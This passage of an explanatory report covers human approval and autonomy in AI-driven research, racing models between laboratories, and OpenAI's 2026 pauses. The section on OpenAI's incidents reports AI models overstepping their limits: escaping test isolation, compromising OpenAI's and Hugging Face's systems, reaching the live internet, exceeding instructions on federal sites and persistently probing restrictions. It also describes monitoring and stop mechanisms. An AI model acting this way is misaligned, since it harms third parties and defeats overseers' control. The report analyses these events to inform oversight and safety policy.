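A single autonomy level is also a poor basis for deciding what a system may do. *Discovery Foundation Models* recommends granting permission separately for each action and setting. A model may be good enough to propose an experiment but not have permission to run it, and a robot may run a fixed protocol without choosing the research question. Success in one laboratory doesn't automatically justify the same permission in another.

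### Where approval is cheap and where it is expensive

How much human approval slows a step depends mainly on how long the step would take without it. If a step takes time t and approval adds a delay a, the step takes (t + a)/t times as long. When a person spends one minute approving each one-second proof check, the process takes 61 times as long. Spending a day approving an eight-week attempt to make a material adds less than 2 per cent to the total time.

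In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) proposes that scientists choose which biomedical experiments to pursue while AI continuously checks the hypotheses against the results. The human decision adds little delay because it comes just before the experiment, which is already slow.

Requiring human approval slows research the most when experiments are short and one leads straight to the next. A robot that takes two hours per experiment can start 12 a day, but only five if a person must approve each one between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Coley and colleagues estimated that some of the projects they reviewed would have needed tens or hundreds of human interventions if the systems had been unable to interpret their own results.

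| Step | How often it occurs | Cost of human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Once per project | Low |
| Proposing hypotheses | Up to thousands of times | High for each one, low for a shortlist |
| Running code in isolation or checking proofs | Constantly | High |
| Routine experiments within tested limits | Many times a day | High for each one, low for a whole batch |
| Hazardous or irreversible experiments | Rarely | Low compared with the possible harm |
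| Interpreting results | After each round | Moderate |
| Publishing | Once per result | Low |

People who approve a shortlist of hypotheses may reject the ideas that only a machine would have tried. King points out that scientists learn from similar textbooks and may share biases, while an AI system can keep alternatives that people would discard early. A panel that approves only sensible-looking hypotheses would remove many of the unlikely ones that Kitano wants to test.

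Approving routine experiments in batches avoids most of the delay. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that injects samples into an instrument and analyses the results. A person approves each campaign once, including its objective, method, candidate samples, injection volume and budget. The agent can then submit samples, repeat failed measurements and close the campaign. It cannot approve its own campaign, exceed the budget, delete records or alter the history of its actions. People can also withdraw its permission to act, which stops it before its next action that would change anything.

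*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes software for physics laboratories that gives an AI agent one of three levels of autonomy. In "safe" mode, the agent can only read data and check the state of the instruments. In "unsafe" mode, it can also run code that changes settings or starts measurements, but a person must approve each such operation in a dialogue box. "Dangerous" mode approves everything automatically and is for simulations or well-understood conditions.

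A laboratory can estimate the average saving from reviewing an action by multiplying the chance that the action is harmful, the loss it would cause and the chance that a reviewer would catch it. Review is worthwhile if the saving exceeds its cost. Suppose one action in 1,000 would damage equipment worth $100,000, and reviewers catch half of such actions. Review then saves an average of $50 per action, so it is worthwhile if it costs $20. If the worst outcome is a crashed program that costs $100 to restart, the same review saves only five cents per action.

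### Interlocks and human authorisation

In a laboratory, an AI system can cause physical harm even if every command it gives is allowed. King warns that it may combine permitted operations into an unsafe sequence, and he proposes several layers of protection:

- Interlocks and collision-avoidance systems should limit what the equipment can do, whatever the AI planner commands. An interlock is a device that blocks an unsafe action, such as the lock that keeps a centrifuge shut while it spins.
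- Hazard models that software can read should restrict chemical and biological operations.
- The laboratory should monitor continuously for abnormal conditions.
- A person should explicitly authorise any hazardous or irreversible action.
- The emergency stop should work independently of the AI.

According to King, even the most capable planner should be "physically unable to override a safety interlock". This rule suits developers who want autonomy as well as those who want safety. An interlock doesn't delay safe actions or require human intervention, so it doesn't count against a system's autonomy even under the strictest definition. Requiring human authorisation would count against it under that definition, which is a good reason for a challenge to exempt authorisation explicitly.

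In the sample-injection system, the Stop control in the agent's software cancels what the agent is doing but doesn't interrupt an injection the instrument has already started. King's rules would require a separate way to stop the instrument.

Interlocks protect only against hazards that their designers anticipated. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) explains that software for keeping a robot within safe limits cannot cover a hazard missing from its model and does not check for contaminated samples. An interlock also cannot stop a system from releasing dangerous biological information, so the paper calls for separate biosecurity controls that would specify which requests a system may handle, which databases it can reach and when a person must review its answers.

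Human authorisation can also fail if the person only clicks a button. King says reviewers need enough information, time, authority and competence to intervene. *Discovery Foundation Models* proposes showing them the exact procedure, the uncertainties, the alternatives and the conditions for stopping instead of a polished summary. Even then, *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* warns that fully autonomous systems might produce results too advanced for people to understand or verify.

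The same difficulty affects automated AI research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a 2024 call by scientists for a red line against AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. It adds that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A company could satisfy the wording by having a manager approve a month of work that nobody had examined.

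### Positions on full autonomy

Kitano, King and Rodriques want AI scientists that can eventually run research themselves. They expect such systems to work faster and on a larger scale, and to find things people would miss. King would let a system choose its own scientific questions within a field, but he thinks deciding which objectives society should pursue is a political and ethical matter for people. He would give a system more autonomy only after it had proved reliable with less, and he does not accept skill at analysing the literature as proof that a system can run a chemistry laboratory.

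In *Risks of AI scientists*, Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025) put safety first more firmly, arguing that developers "must prioritize risk control over autonomous capabilities". An AI scientist might follow every step of a chemical procedure correctly and still produce a toxic gas that an experienced chemist would have foreseen. A malicious user might also ask for several harmless components that become dangerous in combination. Checking each answer separately would miss both problems, so Tang, Jin and colleagues want developers to judge the system's whole course of action.

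One proposal is to start a system on well-understood, low-risk tasks and expand its permissions as it meets safety standards. Experts would closely supervise riskier work until automatic protections improve. Developers would need certification and users would need a licence, much as car makers and drivers do. A committee of experts could also approve each request that involves a critical tool.

Tang and colleagues accept that more thorough checks make a system slower, but do not estimate by how much. Their committee would work only if the list of critical tools were short. If an agent made 50 requests a day to use these tools, and each needed ten minutes of discussion, the committee would spend more than eight hours a day on them. Their gradual approach differs from King's mostly in emphasis. King starts from the goal of autonomy and adds conditions, while Tang and colleagues want the conditions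 in place before developers pursue more autonomy.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reject full autonomy. They examined product descriptions, news reports and research on AI agents, and considered how greater autonomy would affect values such as safety, privacy and accuracy. They found potential benefits, including more help with complicated tasks, but concluded that the risks grow as people give up control. An early error can spread through later steps, and people may trust a system too much because it is usually right.

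The main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The example supports keeping people in charge of decisions that could be catastrophic. It is weaker evidence for keeping them in charge of a robot that mixes harmless powders, since an error there might waste only a morning.

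The argument also depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Mitchell and colleagues' scale puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the highest level, which would include many AI scientists already in use. Elsewhere they define fully autonomous agents as able to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, a research agent confined to an isolated computer would fall outside the ban, as long as it could not escape. The second definition is more practical because it is based on loss of control rather than on programming. Mitchell and colleagues prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control, which would be compatible with much of the research at King's Level 3.

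Other critics start from what scientists and society need. In *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) asks whether such tools are necessary and suggests that they may prove more harmful than slower research led by people. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* recommends deciding which tasks people should keep even if that is less efficient. It compares this to teaching children to write by hand, which is slower than typing but helps them learn. King worries that scientists who never analyse raw data themselves may be unable to recognise a misleading automated analysis. If so, keeping some work for people would help keep their oversight effective.

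### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose building AI that can do science without pursuing goals. Their system, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls Scientist AI, would generate theories to explain observations and use those theories to answer questions. For example, a researcher could ask how likely a drug is to slow a disease, and the system would answer without trying to influence the outcome. They hope that a system with no goals of its own would have no reason to deceive people or resist correction.

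Useful research needs action, such as testing a theory about a battery in a real one, and Scientist AI would not qualify as an AI scientist under King's definition if it could not run experiments. It could still help choose them. A researcher could ask it which of ten experiments would best distinguish two theories, then run that experiment and report the result. Relying on a researcher in this way would add little delay in a field where each experiment takes weeks, but a great deal where a robot could run hundreds a day.

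A laboratory in a hurry would be tempted to send the model's answers straight to its robots and feed the results back automatically. The combined system would then choose actions and learn from their effects, so it would be an agent even if the model itself had no goals. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge that users could turn Scientist AI into an agent, intentionally or by accident. They add that giving it new observations could make it more aware of its own situation.

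Their remedy is to also use Scientist AI as a guardrail. The guardrail would judge whether a question posed an unacceptable risk before the main system received it, and would judge each answer before the system gave it. The main system could be another AI agent or another copy of Scientist AI. They require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks, since a more capable agent might find a way around it.

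This requirement is hard to meet, because a goal-free system would have to keep up with the best agents while large companies invest heavily in those agents. A guardrail that is a copy of the system it checks may also share that system's mistakes. Bengio and his colleagues do not expect technology to be enough and also call for laws and international treaties. The proposal is most persuasive for research where people can run the experiments themselves without losing much time.

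### Whether speed requires autonomy

Evidence on human-AI teams gives some support to those who want people to step back. King cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but significantly worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Losses were most common in decision-making tasks, and gains were more likely in open-ended creative tasks. When the AI was better than the person, human involvement often made the result worse.

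Adding a human check to an AI system improves decisions only if the person can recognise where the system is weak. Suppose the system is right in 90 of 100 cases and the person in 70. If the person overrules it in 20 cases chosen at random, the team will be right in about 86. If the person overrules it only in ten difficult cases, where the system would get five right and the person seven, the team will be right in 92.

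These experiments measured how well people and AI performed, not how quickly science advanced, and they did not cover whole research projects. Average performance is also a poor guide to rare disasters. A person who chooses experiments less well than the system may still notice that one of them would start a fire. The results therefore support leaving routine choices to a system that makes them better than people do, but they do not support removing human authorisation for dangerous ones.

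The right division of work will also change as the systems improve. King gives the example of chess, where human judgement once helped teams of people and computers but could become useless or harmful as the programs grew stronger. He concludes that requiring approval for every action may slow science without making it more reliable, and that oversight should depend on the system's record, the uncertainty and the consequences of a mistake.

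Agents spend most of an interactive session at Anthropic waiting for people. Removing the wait would probably speed up the team by much less than it shortened a session, because one person can supervise several agents and do other work while they run. Judging by OpenAI's figures on interventions, agents also need some of the help they wait for.

Physical laboratories need people even when nobody has to approve the experiments. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) describes laboratories that work around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer treatment. King adds that people still load plates, replace supplies and clear faults in many automated laboratories. Such a laboratory may save more time with a robot that can recover from a jam overnight than with one that is allowed to choose its own experiments.

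## Racing to be first and the risks accepted

A robot that jams overnight delays a laboratory's work by a few hours. If a rival is pursuing the same goal, those hours can decide who reaches it first, and the laboratory may look for other delays to remove, including its safety checks.

The temptation to accept risks in order to be first depends on what the runner-up gets. Only one group can be the first to prove the Riemann hypothesis or get a machine-written paper through peer review. Two companies can both build an automated AI researcher, but the first to do so might use it to extend its lead, so they may race as if only one could win.

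### A game with two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories are competing for a discovery worth 100 to whichever makes it first and nothing to the other. If they behave alike, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A laboratory that skips its checks while the other keeps them raises its chance to 75 per cent, but it also takes on a 5 per cent chance of an accident that would mean a loss of 200, or 10 on average.

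| Average result for one laboratory | Its rival keeps the checks | Its rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the checks | 50 | 25 |
| It skips the checks | 65 | 40 |

A laboratory that skips the checks gains 25 and loses 10 whatever its rival does, so both skip them. Neither is then ahead, and each ends up with 40 instead of 50. Both laboratories judge the danger correctly, and both would prefer a race in which everyone kept the checks.

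Neither laboratory counts harm to outsiders when it decides whether to skip. Suppose each accident also did 2,000 of damage to other people. If both laboratories skipped, the average damage would be 200, twice the value of the discovery, but neither would have a reason to act differently. A law that made them pay for the damage would change that, because once an accident costs a laboratory more than 500, its average loss from skipping exceeds the 25 it gains.

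Making second place worth more than 60 would also help, because the extra chance of winning would then be worth less than 10 and skipping checks would no longer be worthwhile. Skipping is also worthwhile only if it saves real time. If a laboratory's unchecked code keeps failing, skipping might raise its chance of winning only to 58 per cent, a gain of 8 against a loss of 10.

The laboratories could agree to keep their checks, but each would then gain 15 by secretly breaking the agreement. If they race every year and the cheating is discovered, the rival will stop checking too, and both will lose 10 in every later race. Two such races more than cancel the cheater's gain. If they race only once, the threat of retaliation doesn't deter cheating.

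### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race of that last kind. It assumes the first true AI will be so powerful that finishing first matters enormously. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

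A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

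- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely to fail. That costs ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting further equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is above 1, they take every precaution.

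Armstrong and colleagues also solve two other cases. In one, each team knows only its own capability, and in the other, every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
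| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In these examples, adding teams makes the race more dangerous, though it can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Lower enmity between teams also makes the race safer. A higher μ does too, because capability then matters more and a team gains relatively little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Rumours about rivals spurred OpenAI to start the Navier–Stokes run that ended in a dispute over credit. By the same reasoning, the figures companies now publish on automated research could add to the pressure. However, Armstrong and colleagues point out that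 secrecy makes it harder for rivals to trust each other and reach agreements.

Nobody can measure μ or e for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also has teams choose a level of safety only once, and it leaves out the smaller accidents that warn real developers before a disaster, while they can still stop.

The teams in the model cut safety even though a disaster harms all of them, whichever team causes it. This result doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A company's sincere fear of a catastrophe therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be careful.

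### Races among structural biologists

Models like these show that racing could lower standards. The best evidence that it does so in science comes from *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), a study of structural biologists. These researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, mostly by growing crystals and firing X-rays at them. They can improve a structure by spending more time on the crystals or on fitting a model to the data. They usually can't see how far a rival has got.

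The scientists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which calculates or independently checks several measures of quality, including how detailed the X-ray data is. Researchers can't inflate these scores, and the scores don't depend on whether anyone finds the protein interesting.

To estimate which proteins looked worth racing for before anyone had solved their structures, Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure. They used facts known in advance, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers on the protein. The predictions explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in citations. Hill and Stein counted a structure as part of a race if another team was working on an identical or nearly identical protein at the same time.

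They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with proteins at the 10th:

| Outcome | Important proteins compared with unimportant ones |
|---|---|
| Chance of being in a race | 3.8 percentage points higher, from a base of about 6% |
| Time from collecting data to depositing the structure | About two and a half months shorter, from a base of about 1.8 years |
| Quality | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

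If the quality scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.7 standard deviations means that the average structure of a protein important to other scientists scored lower than about three quarters of the unimportant ones.

Difficulty seems to explain little of the gap in quality between structures of important proteins and others. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the structure, which is a good predictor of difficulty, the gap shrank by only about a tenth. When they compared projects led by the same scientist, the gap was about half a standard deviation, so careless scientists choosing important proteins can't explain all of it. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.

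The study's most useful check was a comparison with structural-genomics groups, which received public money to solve a wide variety of proteins and make later discoveries easier. These groups cared less about being first, and only 19 per cent of their structures in the study appeared in a journal, compared with 83 per cent of the others. If difficulty caused quality to drop for important structures, it should drop equally in both kinds of laboratory. Instead, it fell less steeply in the structural-genomics groups, whose important structures seem to have taken slightly longer than their other ones.

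These groups also worked faster. They typically deposited a structure 0.6 years after collecting the data, compared with 1.7 years elsewhere, and their structures were of higher quality on average. Part of the reason is that they studied smaller, simpler proteins and often didn't write a paper. Still, a developer that publishes quickly has not necessarily cut corners.

Scientists weren't randomly assigned to the two kinds of laboratory, so other differences between the groups could matter. Hill and Stein therefore ran a survey experiment in which they randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who believed they faced strong competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. The survey can't show what they would do in their own laboratories, but it covered several fields, so the effect is probably not limited to protein research.

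Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment, at an estimated $120,000 for a typical structure. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion, and conclude that it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down.

The result applies only partly to AI scientists. Proof checkers catch hasty mistakes in mathematics, so rushing there would harm other things, such as credit to earlier authors or the security around the agents. A second team can also replace a poor protein structure by repeating the experiment more carefully, but that would not undo an intrusion into another company's computers.

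### What the runner-up loses

Scientific races are less harsh on the loser than the game with two laboratories. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a protein structure were 2.6 per cent less likely to publish at all and about 20 per cent less likely to publish in a top journal. If coming second in the game were worth 80 instead of nothing, a laboratory that skipped the checks would gain 5 and lose 10, so neither laboratory would skip them.

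People act on how likely they think they are to be beaten, though. iSchools, an association of university information schools, describes a survey in which 877 structural biologists put that chance at 27 per cent and significantly overestimated both the chance and the harm of being beaten. In the data for *Race to the Bottom*, only about 8 per cent of the structures from ordinary laboratories were in a race, although that figure excludes teams that gave up before depositing anything.

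More information might therefore calm these biologists, because they would learn that they probably have no rival. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more information makes the race more dangerous, because the teams already know they have rivals and learn how close they are. AI companies are more like those teams, since they know who their competitors are.

A company that loses the race to a famous proof can still sell its model, so the reward for a single discovery is probably too small to make the company reckless. The danger is greater if a company believes it could never catch up after falling behind in automated AI research.

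### OpenAI's incidents and pauses in 2026

OpenAI set a date for an automated researcher and then had to decide several times in one summer whether to keep training its models. In July 2026, it ran internal tests of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their safeguards reduced so that it could measure the full risk. During the tests, the models got past controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

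| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Shut down a service used for training, then restored it with more restrictions |
| 7 August | Confined work on its Astra model to more secure research environments |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 1 September | Rated Astra as "critical" for its cyberattack abilities |
| 6 September | Announced that it had reached its research-intern milestone |
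| 20 September | Stopped a training run after an agent reached the live internet, and later paused much more work |
| 1 October | Resumed training |
| 18 November | Published safeguards for research, internal use and public release |

The first pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes "great cost and delays" to the new security standards. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the secure environments first, while much other work on Astra waited. It also began to monitor more of its training, which takes extra computing equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference computing it monitors. A company with a fixed supply of chips would have to do about 17 per cent less of the monitored work to make room for the monitoring.

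The "critical" rating means Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says such a model requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, about a month after restricting research on it.

The September incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's network controls and a weakness in its safety case for the training run. The agent was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web. OpenAI, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), says the safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes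 AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the suspension lasted 11 days.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided on the wider pause hours after disclosing a different set of incidents on 25 September. Over the summer, agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions in gathering and distributing information, though they did not appear to expose anything that was not already public. If Condon's dating is right, OpenAI let some other work on its most capable models continue for several days after the agent reached the internet.

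### Where the computing went

A developer that pauses work on one model can use its computer chips for others. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent, after a sharp drop in July. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which OpenAI says offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

These percentages also imply that total computing fell by a little over 2 per cent. If Astra-class work had 100 units of computing before the restriction, it lost about 59, and other work gained 85 per cent of that, or about 50. That gain was a rise of 17.2 per cent, so other work must have started with about 293 units. The total therefore fell from 393 units to about 384.

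Whether this shift is a problem depends on the restriction's purpose. OpenAI wanted to keep a model with dangerous abilities in a more secure environment, and moving researchers to less capable models is a sensible way to do that. But it does much less to slow AI research as a whole. A rule meant to do that would have to limit total computing or the abilities that developers train, not just the use of one model.

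The shift also reduces what a company loses by being cautious. In the two-laboratory game, a laboratory that keeps its checks while its rival skips them loses half its chance of winning. A company that can move nearly all the affected computing to other useful research loses much less, so it can restrict a dangerous model even during a race. The figures cover only one week and certain reinforcement-learning work. They don't include the earlier decline in July or the loss from delaying the largest planned run.

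### The case that ambitious goals added to the risk

OpenAI announced its research dates in October 2025, and serious incidents followed within a year. The closest link between a research goal and unsafe behaviour comes from a report by the technology news site IT Brief New Zealand on an OpenAI model built for long tasks. OpenAI used the model for mathematical work that led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company said the persistence that let the model work for long periods also gave it more chances to do things its users had not authorised. When it met a restriction, it was more likely to keep probing than earlier models, which tended to stop.

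A developer that wants discoveries has a reason to train for persistence, because a research system that gives up at the first obstacle will not prove much. In this case the risk came from that persistence, so a developer could encounter it without racing competitors or skipping checks. The failures appeared in a limited, monitored trial inside OpenAI, which then withdrew access, added tests, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and restored the model with restrictions.

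Competition is a second reason for suspicion. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) quotes a former employee who said that OpenAI had "less of a luxury to slow down" because Google and Anthropic might pull ahead. That was in February, five months before the first pause. However, the remark is evidence of commercial rivalry, which would push OpenAI to hurry even if it had never promised an automated researcher.

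The July incident is a poor fit for the theory that developers are racing recklessly. It happened during a safety test, and a cautious company with no discovery goal would also want to know whether its models could carry out cyberattacks. Haste might explain why the controls around the test were too weak, but nothing OpenAI has published shows that it knew of the weakness and delayed fixing it to meet a deadline.

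eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which advanced models reached real organisations' systems during evaluations. Anthropic's measure of how much research its model leads has no deadline, so such an incident can probably happen without a dated milestone. Competition could still be a cause, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta compete with one another. A simpler possible explanation is that models with these abilities are hard to contain.

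### The case that OpenAI put safety first

OpenAI stopped valuable work twice and told Condon's news agency that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. The first pause came only weeks before its deadline for the research intern, which suggests that the deadline was not its only concern. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing for experiments on Astra-class models went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures.

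The pause is good evidence that the deadline did not override every other concern, but it would be stronger evidence if it had forced OpenAI to miss the date. OpenAI still announced the milestone on time. Its evidence for the milestone came largely from coding agents that researchers already used every day, and a pause in training newer models would not have taken those agents away.

The company also had other reasons to stop. The July incident had harmed another business, and by September lawmakers were pressing AI developers to slow down. A company that cared only about its reputation and legal liability might well have paused too. Outsiders can't easily check how the company behaves out of public view, because they may not hear of every incident. Kahn reports that a separate group of OpenAI's agents took over a page on a German wiki and that the company failed to disclose it.

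The research goal may therefore have made OpenAI accept more risk or made no difference, or the prospect of automated research may even have made the company more careful. Hill and Stein could compare thousands of protein structures and had a comparison group of laboratories with weaker reasons to hurry. For OpenAI, there are only a few incidents and two pauses to examine, and there is no company with the same models and customers but no deadline to compare it with.

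Internal records could give better evidence of whether the September goal increased the risk. A record of managers citing the date when they postponed a security repair would be direct evidence that it did. Records of how long safety reviews took would also help, particularly if reviews became shorter as the date approached. An outside assessor with the kind of access METR had at Anthropic could look for both.

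### Safeguards after the pauses

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as something the company is still working towards, because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody expected. The failure eight days earlier illustrates the difficulty. A well-structured argument can still rest on a false assumption about a network, so somebody has to test the assumptions as well as read the argument.

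OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out protections for each stage from research to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains its models in environments with no internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the job. OpenAI can also stop the output of a model used in research within 35 seconds of an order.

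The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the work if they could not. An agent might therefore keep running for an hour after being flagged before anybody stopped it. Automatic stops remove most of that delay for the events they cover, but other events still depend on how quickly people notice and decide.

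Automatic stops also suit a developer in a race because they cause little delay when nothing is wrong, and when a rival is close behind, no manager has to choose between meeting a deadline and heeding a warning that may be false. But the monitoring requires extra computing every day, whether or not an incident occurs.

### Slowing down alone

In the two-laboratory game, a laboratory that returns to its checks while its rival keeps skipping them falls from 40 to 25, and the rival rises from 40 to 65. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's similar view that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground, and that OpenAI's own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing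 each limit.

A company that argues for a shared limit may also benefit from it, since the limit would hold back rivals that hadn't paused. This isn't a reason to reject the limit, because each laboratory in the game would end up with 50 instead of 40 under an agreement that both could check. Outsiders, who were not consulted, would also gain.

The agreement would have to include every serious competitor, and some answer to different governments. In September, President Donald Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI. Condon reports that Trump later said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. The companies' proposal is also unfinished. OpenAI wants the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model, but it has not specified the threshold or how a developer would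 pass.

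## Whether these goals crowd out safety work

Monitoring a model takes staff and computing power that a company could otherwise spend on making discoveries. Crowding out happens when people put less effort into one task because another is rewarded more. A famous goal could shrink safety work without any manager deciding to cut it, as researchers move to the projects that win attention. Pursuing the goal could also help safety work, because an AI system that is good at research might be good at safety research too.

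### A model with two tasks

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of workers who divide their effort among several tasks. In a simple version, a developer puts effort d into discovery and effort s into safety. Each unit of discovery effort earns a reward a, and each unit of safety effort earns b. A reward can be money, fame or the satisfaction of doing something worthwhile. The total cost of the effort is

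½(d² + s²) + g·d·s

The squares mean that each extra unit of effort on a task costs more than the last. The number g, between −1 and 1, measures how the tasks affect each other. It is positive if they compete, for instance for the same engineers and chips, and negative if work on one makes the other easier.

The developer adds safety effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which happens when s + g·d = b. For discovery, the condition is d + g·s = a. Solving the two equations gives

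s = (b − g·a)/(1 − g²)

With b fixed at 1, the results are:

| How the tasks interact | Reward for discovery (a) | Safety effort | Discovery effort | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (g = 0.5) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| They compete (g = 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| They compete (g = 0.5) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| They help each other (g = −0.5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| They help each other (g = −0.5) | 2 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 44% |

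When the tasks compete, doubling the reward for discovery reduces safety work to zero, even though the reward for safety is unchanged. The same change raises safety effort by a third when the tasks help each other. The disagreement between people who fear discovery goals and people who welcome them is largely about the sign of g, meaning whether the tasks compete or help each other.

Safety's share of effort falls in both cases, even where the amount of safety work grows, so a falling share does not prove crowding out. It may still be a problem, because if more powerful systems need twice as much safety work, a one-third increase will not be enough.

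Raising the reward for safety can offset the incentive to work on discovery. With g at 0.5 and a at 2, increasing b from 1 to 1.5 brings safety effort back to 0.67. But nobody can reward good safety work without being able to observe it. Holmström and Milgrom showed that when an important task is hard to measure, it can be better to weaken the rewards for the measurable one, because strong rewards draw effort away from other tasks. If discovery and safety compete, this is an argument for smaller discovery prizes.

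### Data on safety's share of effort

The most useful data would be how much safety work developers did before and after they adopted a goal, but no major developer seems to publish it.

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2 per cent of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety, though the number of such articles more than quadrupled in those years. The period ended before most of the goals for AI scientists had much influence, and a lot of safety work inside companies never becomes a paper.

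There seems to be no similar count of how many papers about AI scientists discuss risk. King's survey shows that proposals for the Nobel Turing Challenge have discussed safety more over the years, but writing about safety takes far less effort than doing safety work.

The share of researchers working on safety depends on what counts as safety work. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers. Fifty study only how to keep advanced models under control, and another 150 train models to follow instructions, which makes a product both safer and easier to sell. Safety researchers make up 5 per cent of the total if the 150 are excluded and 20 per cent if they are included.

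OpenAI gave figures for the computing it used for monitoring and for safety tests of Astra in the summer of 2026, but they have no baseline from before October 2025, when it set its dates for automating research. Monitoring also protects an existing model, which is different from learning how to build a safer one.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. In both 2025 editions, the best overall grade was a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. The grades rely partly on what companies disclose about their policies and practices, so a low grade may reflect secrecy as well as neglect. They don't show whether pursuing a discovery goal reduced a company's safety work.

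### The case that automated research helps safety

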